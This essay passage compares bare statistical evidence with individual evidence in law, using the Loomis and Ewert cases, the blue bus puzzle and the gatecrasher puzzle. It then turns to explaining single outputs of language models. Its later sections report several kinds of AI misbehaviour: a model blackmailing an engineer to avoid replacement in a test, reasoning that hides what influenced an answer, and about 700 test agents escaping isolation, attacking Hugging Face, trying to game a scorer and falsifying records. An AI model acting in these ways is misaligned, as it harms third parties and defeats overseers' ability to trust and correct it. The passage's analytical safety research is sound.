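In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned these ratings when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of the information against him because the formula was secret, and that using a score drawn from group data violated his right to an individualised sentence.

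Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State v. Loomis* (2016). He could check the answers and public records that had gone into his score, but not how the company weighed them. Judges could continue to use COMPAS, but the reports they receive must carry written warnings that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than a particular high-risk individual, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned its treatment of minority offenders. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score.

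The court required reasons from the judge instead of the software. That is a safeguard if the judge would have reached the same sentence without the score, but then it is hard to see why she needs the score. If the score does change the sentence, her stated reasons may leave out its influence. The warning about groups is also puzzling, because a score that cannot identify a high-risk individual seems a poor thing to consider when sentencing one. The court didn't say how much less weight the score should get for that reason.

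*Ewert v. Canada* (2018) concerned a similar gap in the evidence for the same kind of tool. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to five psychological and actuarial tools that the prison service used to assess his risk. He argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous offenders. Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible.

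The majority of Canada's Supreme Court held that the service had breached this duty by continuing to use the tools without checking them, although it had known of the concerns since 2000. The court did not find that the tools were inaccurate for Indigenous people, and Ewert did not have to prove that they were. Two dissenting judges thought the duty covered the correctness of records, such as the offender's age and convictions, but not the validity of a test.

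Neither court ordered anyone to disclose a formula. Wisconsin's court responded to missing validation by having judges warned about it, while the majority in Canada held that failing to investigate the problem was itself unlawful. The rulings differed partly because Ewert could rely on a Canadian statute and Loomis had only the general guarantee of due process. If a similar duty applied to the bank, an applicant could make Ewert's argument and ask what the bank had done to find out whether its model works for people with short credit histories. The bank could not answer that question by citing an overall figure of 90%.

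Still, Ewert's victory brought him no closer to an explanation. If the service had validated the tools for Indigenous offenders, it would have had a better statistic, showing how reliable they were for another group he belongs to.

### The blue bus and the gatecrashers

In 1941 Betty Smith was driving through Winthrop, Massachusetts, at one in the morning when a bus forced her into a parked car. She did not see whose bus it was, but only one company, Rapid Transit, had a licence to run a bus route on that street. A civil claimant has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), the state's highest court accepted that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured her claim. But the bus could have been private or chartered, and the court held that she did not have enough evidence to put before a jury.

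Law teachers turned the case into a simpler puzzle, in which a blue bus causes the accident and the defendant runs 80% of the blue buses in town. The probability that the bus was the defendant's seems to be well over half, yet most people are reluctant to hold the company liable. The 80% figure is bare statistical evidence, which shows only how common something is in a group the defendant belongs to.

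The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave another version in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 climbed the fence. Nobody issued tickets. The organiser picks a spectator at random and sues him for the price of admission. The chance that the spectator is a gatecrasher is 50.1%, so the organiser should win, and if he wins against one spectator, he should win against all of them. If admission costs £10, the organiser has lost £5,010.

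| What the court orders | Organiser receives | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | £0 | 501 gatecrashers pay nothing |
| Everyone pays £10 | £10,000 | 499 people pay twice |
| Everyone pays £5.01 | £5,010 | 499 people pay £5.01 too much, 501 pay £4.99 too little |

Suppose 1,000 spectators attend an event, only 499 of them paid the £10 admission, and no one can tell which. A court that wants to make as few mistakes as possible should order everyone to pay £10. Ordering everyone to pay £5.01 would recover exactly the right total but charge every individual the wrong amount. California's highest court accepted something similar to this equal split in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug couldn't tell which company had made it, so each manufacturer had to pay according to its share of the market. But those companies had all sold the drug,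 whereas the 499 spectators had done nothing wrong.

Raising the percentage doesn't remove the problem. If 900 of the 1,000 had climbed the fence, a court that held everyone liable would be right 90% of the time, as often as the bank's model. The 100 people who had paid could still ask what evidence the court had against them individually.

One practical answer, which Judge Richard Posner suggested in a 1998 decision, is that a claimant who offers only statistics has probably not looked very hard for other evidence. Smith might have asked for the company's timetable or questioned its drivers, and courts should give claimants a reason to do so. This may well explain some rulings, and it suggests that a bank should ask for a payslip before refusing a doubtful applicant. But it doesn't explain why the gatecrasher case still seems wrong when everyone knows no better evidence exists.

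### The same probability, a different verdict

The psychologist Gary Wells tested these reactions in experiments published in 1992. Participants read about a woman whose dog had been killed by a bus, and decided whether the Blue Bus Company was liable. In one version, the company ran 80% of the buses on that road. In another, an attendant had recorded a blue bus going by just before the accident, and a check showed that his records were right 80% of the time. Participants' estimates of the probability that a Blue Bus vehicle had killed the dog were about the same in both versions. Yet fewer than one in ten held the company liable based on the traffic figures, compared with about two-thirds based on the attendant's record. Experienced trial judges responded in much the same way.

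Wells also tested whether people simply wanted evidence from the scene, using two versions of the case that both included tyre tracks found there. When an expert reported that the tracks matched 80% of Blue Bus's vehicles and 20% of its competitor's, people were again reluctant to hold the company liable. They were much more willing when an expert used a method that was right 80% of the time and stated that a Blue Bus vehicle had done it.

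Wells concluded that people want evidence that they would have to reject if the defendant turned out not to be responsible. If the bus was grey, the attendant was wrong, but the Blue Bus Company would still run 80% of the traffic. Later experimenters suggested that people respond less rationally than this, and are influenced by how easily they can imagine the defendant's innocence.

This matters for how people present a model's output. A lender could describe the same refusal by saying "Half the people we refuse would repay", which sounds like the traffic figures, or "Our model, which is right 90% of the time, says that you will default", which sounds like the attendant. The second probably convinces more people, partly because they mistake the 90% for the chance that the model is right about this applicant.

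### What the traffic figures lack

Philosophers have asked whether there is a good reason to prefer the attendant's evidence. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that individual evidence has a suitable causal connection with the fact in dispute. If a blue bus went past, its colour caused the attendant to write "blue". The company's share of the traffic, by contrast, neither caused this accident nor resulted from it.

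A tumour causes a shadow on a scan, and the shadow causes the network's output, so by this test the output is evidence about the patient. With a credit score, a default next year cannot cause the score today, but heavy debts can lead to both a high risk score and the default. The neighbours' missed payments have no such connection with whether the woman will repay. Like Eidelson's objection, this test depends on which inputs the model relied on, not on how accurate it is.

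But a causal link does not guarantee useful evidence. Epic's sepsis score was causally connected to the patient's illness through the doctors' orders, but the doctors learned little from it that they didn't already suspect.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If the bus had been grey, the attendant would probably have written "grey", but the traffic figures would have been the same. Enoch and his co-authors think sensitivity matters to courts because of incentives, and that courts should not care about it, or even about knowledge, for its own sake. If a court makes every spectator pay £10 afterwards, someone who pays at the gate spends £20 and someone who climbs the fence spends £10. A legal system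 that relies on statistical evidence of this kind gives people little reason to obey the law.

The bank's table shows that the model refuses 600 of the 9,000 applicants who would repay, or 6.7%. This is an average over all good borrowers, most of whom have stronger files than the woman's, so it doesn't show whether her refusal was sensitive. The refusal was sensitive if the model would have approved her had she been a good borrower. To test that, we have to imagine that she repays and that as little else as possible is different. Perhaps she keeps a job that she would otherwise have lost next spring. Her file today would be identical, so the bank would still have refused her. With a scan, the image would have been different without the tumour.

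In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), Martin Smith says that evidence gives *normic support* to a conclusion if, given that evidence, the conclusion could be false only in some abnormal way that calls for an explanation. If an honest eyewitness names the wrong bus company, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light or a lapse of memory, but a spectator at Cohen's rodeo could turn out to have paid without anything having gone wrong, since 499 people did. Raising the share of gatecrashers from 50.1% to 99% wouldn't provide normic support, because normic support isn't a matter of probability.

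Classifiers do poorly on this account because their errors are expected. When the bank refuses applicants who score 0.42, it expects 58 in 100 of them to repay, so it has nothing to explain if a particular applicant would have repaid. Even a scan model with very few errors has a false-alarm rate that its developers measured and accepted. But a particular false alarm arguably still has a cause, perhaps a scratch on the plate, that an engineer could look for. Fingerprint examiners have a measured error rate too, yet most people would want to know how an examiner came to name the wrong person. It is therefore unclear whether Smith's distinction separates machines from people, or investigated errors from uninvestigated ones.

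### Evidence about her or about people like her

Schauer doubted that the distinction separates two kinds of evidence. In *The Proof* (2022), he extended his argument about generalisations to all evidence, including eyewitness testimony. We trust an eyewitness because people with good eyesight, in good light and with no motive to lie, are usually right about what they saw. If courts reject an 80% probability based on traffic figures but accept a witness who is less reliable than that, they make more mistakes, and each mistake harms someone.

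Wells's example of the attendant supports Schauer up to a point. If we replaced the attendant with a camera that recognises blue buses and is right 80% of the time, it would be strange to call its output bare statistics just because it came with an error rate. We need a track record to know how far to trust the camera, as we do with the attendant, but the output is also evidence. It depends on light from this bus and would probably have been different if the bus had been grey.

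A classifier's output can therefore be as individual as a witness's report, even though a machine produced it from old cases, if it depends on data about the person that vary with the fact in question. The scan model comes close to this when it responds to the tumour. If a credit model gave everybody in the woman's street the same score, that score would be bare statistical evidence, like the traffic figures. A model that has her own payment record is somewhere in between. The accuracy figure by itself is also bare statistical evidence, because it would be the same whether she was a good borrower or a bad one.

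Some philosophers treat the question as one of fairness rather than evidence. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2022), Renée Jorgensen considers police and courts that use crime statistics to predict what particular people will do. She argues that such predictions can respect the right to be treated as an individual, but only if people can foresee which facts will count against them and avoid those facts through their choices. She also objects to using characteristics they did not choose. Making a secret score more accurate would not help meet that standard, though publishing its inputs might help a good deal.

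In *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* (2020), Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil argue that using profile evidence at trial exposes innocent people who fit the profile to a higher risk of conviction than other innocent people facing similar charges. The bank's table could hide the same pattern. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,000 good borrowers have short credit histories, and that this group includes 300 of the 600 wrongly refused applicants. A good borrower with a short credit history then has a 30% chance of refusal, compared with 3.75% for other good borrowers, even though the model is still 90% accurate overall.

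A court owes a defendant more than a bank owes an applicant. When a court orders a spectator to pay, it finds that he climbed the fence, and that finding is false if he did not. Insurers charge young drivers more based on group figures, without claiming that any one of them has caused a crash. The bank can likewise refuse the woman because it loses money on borrowers with her score, without claiming to know whether she would have repaid. But it would go beyond its evidence if it told her in its letter that she would not have repaid.

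## Language models: measured rates and the explanation of a single output

The bank's credit model produces only a score. If the bank had used a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, the refused woman could have asked it for a reason and received a fluent paragraph about her income and debts. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word (a token), and it can produce a plausible reason as easily as any other text. The model's developers usually can't tell whether that reason matches the calculation behind the refusal.

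Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, its developers can't say in any detail why it chose those words and not others. They also don't know why a model that is usually accurate occasionally makes a mistake. According to Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the model learns its own strategies in training, and these are spread over the billions of computations behind each word. Amodei has an interest here, because his essay argues for research that Anthropic does and hopes to profit from, but companies rarely volunteer that they don't understand their own product.

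### What a system card reports

When developers release a language model, they usually publish a system card, which is similar to a model card but longer. It gives benchmark scores and rates of unwanted behavior in tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports that an automated monitor flagged about 2.1% of the model's answers in its reasoning mode as deceptive, compared with 4.8% for the earlier model o3. An answer could be flagged, for instance, because the model claimed to have done something it hadn't.

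Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. Emails revealed that an engineer about to replace it was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the 84% is not an estimate of how often the model blackmails anyone in ordinary use.

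These rates help a company choose between models, but they don't explain what went wrong for a user who received one of the 2.1% of responses that were deceptive. Part of the explanation may be chance. The software usually draws each token at random, according to the probabilities the model gives, so the same prompt can lead to blackmail in one run and not in the next. Even someone who understood the model perfectly might only be able to explain why blackmail was likely.

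### How sure the model is

There are at least three ways to gauge how confident a model is in one answer, and they measure different things. Developers can look up the probability that the model gave to the answer's tokens. The user can ask the model to state a percentage, which is just more text that the model predicts. Or someone can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

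Asking a model the same question several times can sometimes reveal that it is guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. But a wrong answer can also recur. When they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model said two or three in each of ten trials, although the correct answer is one.

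There is good evidence that training affects calibration. In OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, when it learned to predict text. It was less well calibrated after the later stage, in which developers reward the answers they want. A more recent test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, published in January 2025, asked models to state their confidence in their answers to very hard questions. The leading models of the time got fewer than one in ten right, with calibration errors above 70 percentage points. These results exaggerate the problem because the test's makers chose questions that existing models failed. The models tested are also now several generations old. Developers have to measure calibration again for each new model and each kind of question.

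Even a perfectly calibrated model can state falsehoods. Suppose a model doesn't know a particular woman's birthday. If it gives each of the 365 dates an equal probability, it is perfectly calibrated, because each date is right about 0.27% of the time. But if it then picks a date at random and writes "She was born on 15 June" without mentioning the probability, the statement will be false 364 times in 365.

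Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and a language model sorts them by calling a statement valid if it gives it more than a certain probability. They then show that

share of errors the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly − *r* − *δ*

Here *r* is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones. For a birthday it is 2/364, because two answers are valid (the date and "I don't know") and 364 dates are wrong. The other term, *δ*, measures one kind of miscalibration, and the first stage of training tends to make it small. So if a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it will write false ones unless it is badly calibrated.

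For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's minimum error rate can be estimated from the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, a model fresh from the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how often the next item will be new. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier form of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

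That title is too strong for finished products. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise says "I don't know" would never invent anything. Developers can train a language model some way towards this, but common tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks in the paper, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The GPT-5 system card shows the effect on a test of short factual questions:

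| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, has the higher accuracy, although it made almost three times as many false statements as the newer model. If one point were subtracted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state such penalties. If the instructions tell the model to answer only when it is more than 90% confident, a wrong answer should lose nine points, so that answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.9. The bank's break-even threshold is calculated the same way. Stating the penalties would make a model's "I don't know" more useful, but a user who gets a false answer would still learn only how likely it was to be false.

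### The reasoning that models write down

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning looks like the causal explanation that users want. To test whether it is faithful, researchers need to know of something that influenced the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours one option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), it did so in this study 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and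 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that reasoning includes what influenced the answer. When further training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer the hint suggested and its reasoning could be checked for a mention of the hint. Young used two methods to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 read each case. In the other, Young searched for telltale phrases first and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

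| The hint | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | According to the two-stage method |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A person's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| A way to game the grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Improperly obtained information | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models acknowledged dubious sources more often than they acknowledged social pressure, at least by Sonnet's count. Young suggests that training may have taught them to flag ethical violations. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not clearly better.

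The two methods gave different results on the same text. For hints about a person's opinion, the reasoning nearly always acknowledged the influence by one method's count, but only about half the time by the other's. A model might write "the professor suggests B, but let me check" and then arrive at B by a doubtful argument. A phrase search counts that as a mention, but a stricter reader might not accept it as an admission. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Chen's study, which Young attributes to clearer hints, possible changes to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates therefore don't support a precise claim about how often written reasoning is faithful, but they all show that it leaves out real influences.

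A user who reads only the final answer learns even less. In a rougher keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, and the answer did in 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, because the questions asked the models to choose an option, not to explain what had influenced the choice. But many products show only a summary of the reasoning or none of it, so users may never see the more informative part.

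*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In one example, a hint leads a model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that has to stay clear, and this reading supports the hinted answer. The written steps may well have led to the answer, but a reader would think the model had misunderstood a phrase and would not learn that the hint had caused the misreading.

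Researchers can investigate a single output by rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning. If the answers change sharply after a sentence, that sentence probably mattered. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses this resampling to distinguish a hint that produces one glaring error from a hint that slightly biases many steps. Like a tested counterfactual for a credit decision, the method relies on what the model does under altered conditions, not on its own explanation.

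Asking the model afterwards is less reliable. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that planted fragments in a model's reasoning, such as an instruction to avoid naming Einstein because "pseudo-scientific groups" had co-opted his name. The researchers then checked whether the model would disclose the fragment's influence and, as the paper's title indicates, it would not. People do much the same when they explain a choice of stockings without mentioning the influence of their position on the table. But unlike a person's reasoning, the model's leaves a transcript, which an investigator with access can compare with the model's later explanation.

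### Tracing the calculation

Anthropic's researchers have tried to bypass the model's own account and trace its calculation directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. The main obstacle is that a single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons means little to a person. Their method produces a diagram called an attribution graph:

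1. Train a replacement model that imitates the original but uses units, called features, that more often correspond to one recognisable concept. For Haiku there were 30 million.
2. Run the prompt through both models. Add an "error node" wherever the replacement gets the original's internal values wrong, and copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words.
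3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output.
4. Remove the features and links that contributed little, and group related features by hand.
5. Suppress or swap groups of features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, the model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so this is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

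Haiku's explanation of its own calculation can be far from accurate, as an addition problem shows. To add 36 and 59, the model used parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, while another determined that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is the standard schoolbook explanation. The model presumably learned it from such text and learned its own method separately, by practising on sums.

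The account justifies the answer, because anyone can use it to confirm that 36 plus 59 is 95, but it is false as an explanation of how the model produced that answer. This hardly matters in arithmetic. It would matter if a language model refused the woman's loan and gave her income as the reason, because she could check whether her income was too low and still not know whether the model had relied on her postcode.

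Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They chose the published cases from among the successes. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. They also contain error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

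Rudin's objection to explanations that imitate a model applies here too, since the graph describes the replacement model and not Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues accept this, and call the graphs hypotheses until experiments on the original model support them. The fifth step therefore makes the explanation credible, but it takes skilled people much work for one short prompt, and a conversation may run to thousands of words. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, of which researchers have found only a small part.

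A newer method, the Jacobian lens, may be easier to apply. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Researchers use it to look for concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the lens measures how each pattern of internal activity affects the eventual output, averaged over many contexts. According to Anthropic's summary, when the pattern for France is active, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked these patterns, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

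This could reveal an influence that the written reasoning leaves out. If a model's activity contained the concept "the professor's answer" while its text was only about chemistry, an investigator would know where to look. But an average over many contexts shows what a pattern usually does, so the investigator would still have to test what it did in this one. Anthropic also reports that the patterns play no part in most of what a model does, including simple recall and grammar, so a false birthday might come from processing that the lens doesn't cover.

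### Why 700 agents joined an attack

The best-documented attempt to explain particular actions by language models followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

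Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million entries from the main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Nobody could read that much text in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing.

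To study motive, they had the model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Here "motive" means an aim mentioned in the reasoning, and one agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the agent's task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
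| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 agents appeared to be mainly after the scorer, and roughly 30 after solutions or records. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, as an estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises were, so a genuine solution was of little use to them. They were looking for a way to make the scorer accept a false one, which locking up the answers would not prevent.

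Wijk and colleagues say they did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol had made errors elsewhere that they missed for some time, and it often accepted an agent's view of events uncritically. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol, and the team could not rule out that Sol had misled them, though they noticed no case of it. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, all in small and obvious tests as far as the team could tell.

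The table records what the agents wrote, but the hint experiments show that written reasoning can leave out what caused a decision. The obvious check would be to restart an agent just before it joined, remove every mention of the scorer, and see whether it still took part. The investigators could not do this for the research model behind about 95% of the agents because they had no access to it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either.

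Findings based on what the reasoning contains are more secure than those based on what it lacks. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Such passages are hard to read as showing that the agents thought they had permission. The investigators also found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans, but this is weaker evidence because a model can be influenced by something it never writes down, and the searches could have missed a few serious cases. However, the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions.

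The investigation also had to leave out how training had produced this behaviour. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from one another, but the investigators did not follow this up. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fix would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

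### Whether a release decision needs explanations

Someone who puts accuracy first could say that all this effort is irrelevant when a company decides whether to release a model. The company needs to know how often the model will do harm across millions of conversations, and it can't learn that from an explanation of one. At $400,000 each, explanations are also too expensive for everyday mistakes. A user who gets a false birthday needs to know that the model is unreliable about obscure people, and she can learn that better from a measured error rate than from a diagram of features.

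Methods of explanation also need measured results. Anthropic had one team plant a flaw in a model and asked several other teams to find it. According to Amodei, more than one succeeded, and some of them used tools for looking inside the model productively. That is a reason to trust the tools, but it is the same kind of reason that a drug trial or a test set provides.

This view is persuasive for common and fairly harmless errors, which developers can count, but much weaker for rare and serious ones. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no disaster. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at the usual 95% confidence level). If the model handles ten million conversations a day, that would allow 3,000 disasters daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and the ExploitGym tasks were not designed to measure how agents behave when hundreds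 of them can talk to each other.

Amodei adds that behaviour is a poor guide when the suspected fault is deceit, and compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wanted a kind of brain scan for models, and in 2025 he expected reliable ones within five to ten years, while Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in models by 2027. A method that gives insight into a quarter of short prompts falls far short of that. Until better methods exist, an investigator explaining a serious failure has to combine written reasoning, repeated runs and partial views of the calculation, and check each against the others where access allows.

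A falling failure rate may not show that a model has stopped cheating. Suppose OpenAI retrained the model behind the ExploitGym agents and repeated the exercises, and the scorer found no cheating. The agents might have stopped cheating, or they might have become better at getting false solutions past the scorer, which they were trying to do in July. The measured rate would be zero in both cases, so somebody would have to examine individual runs to find out which had happened.
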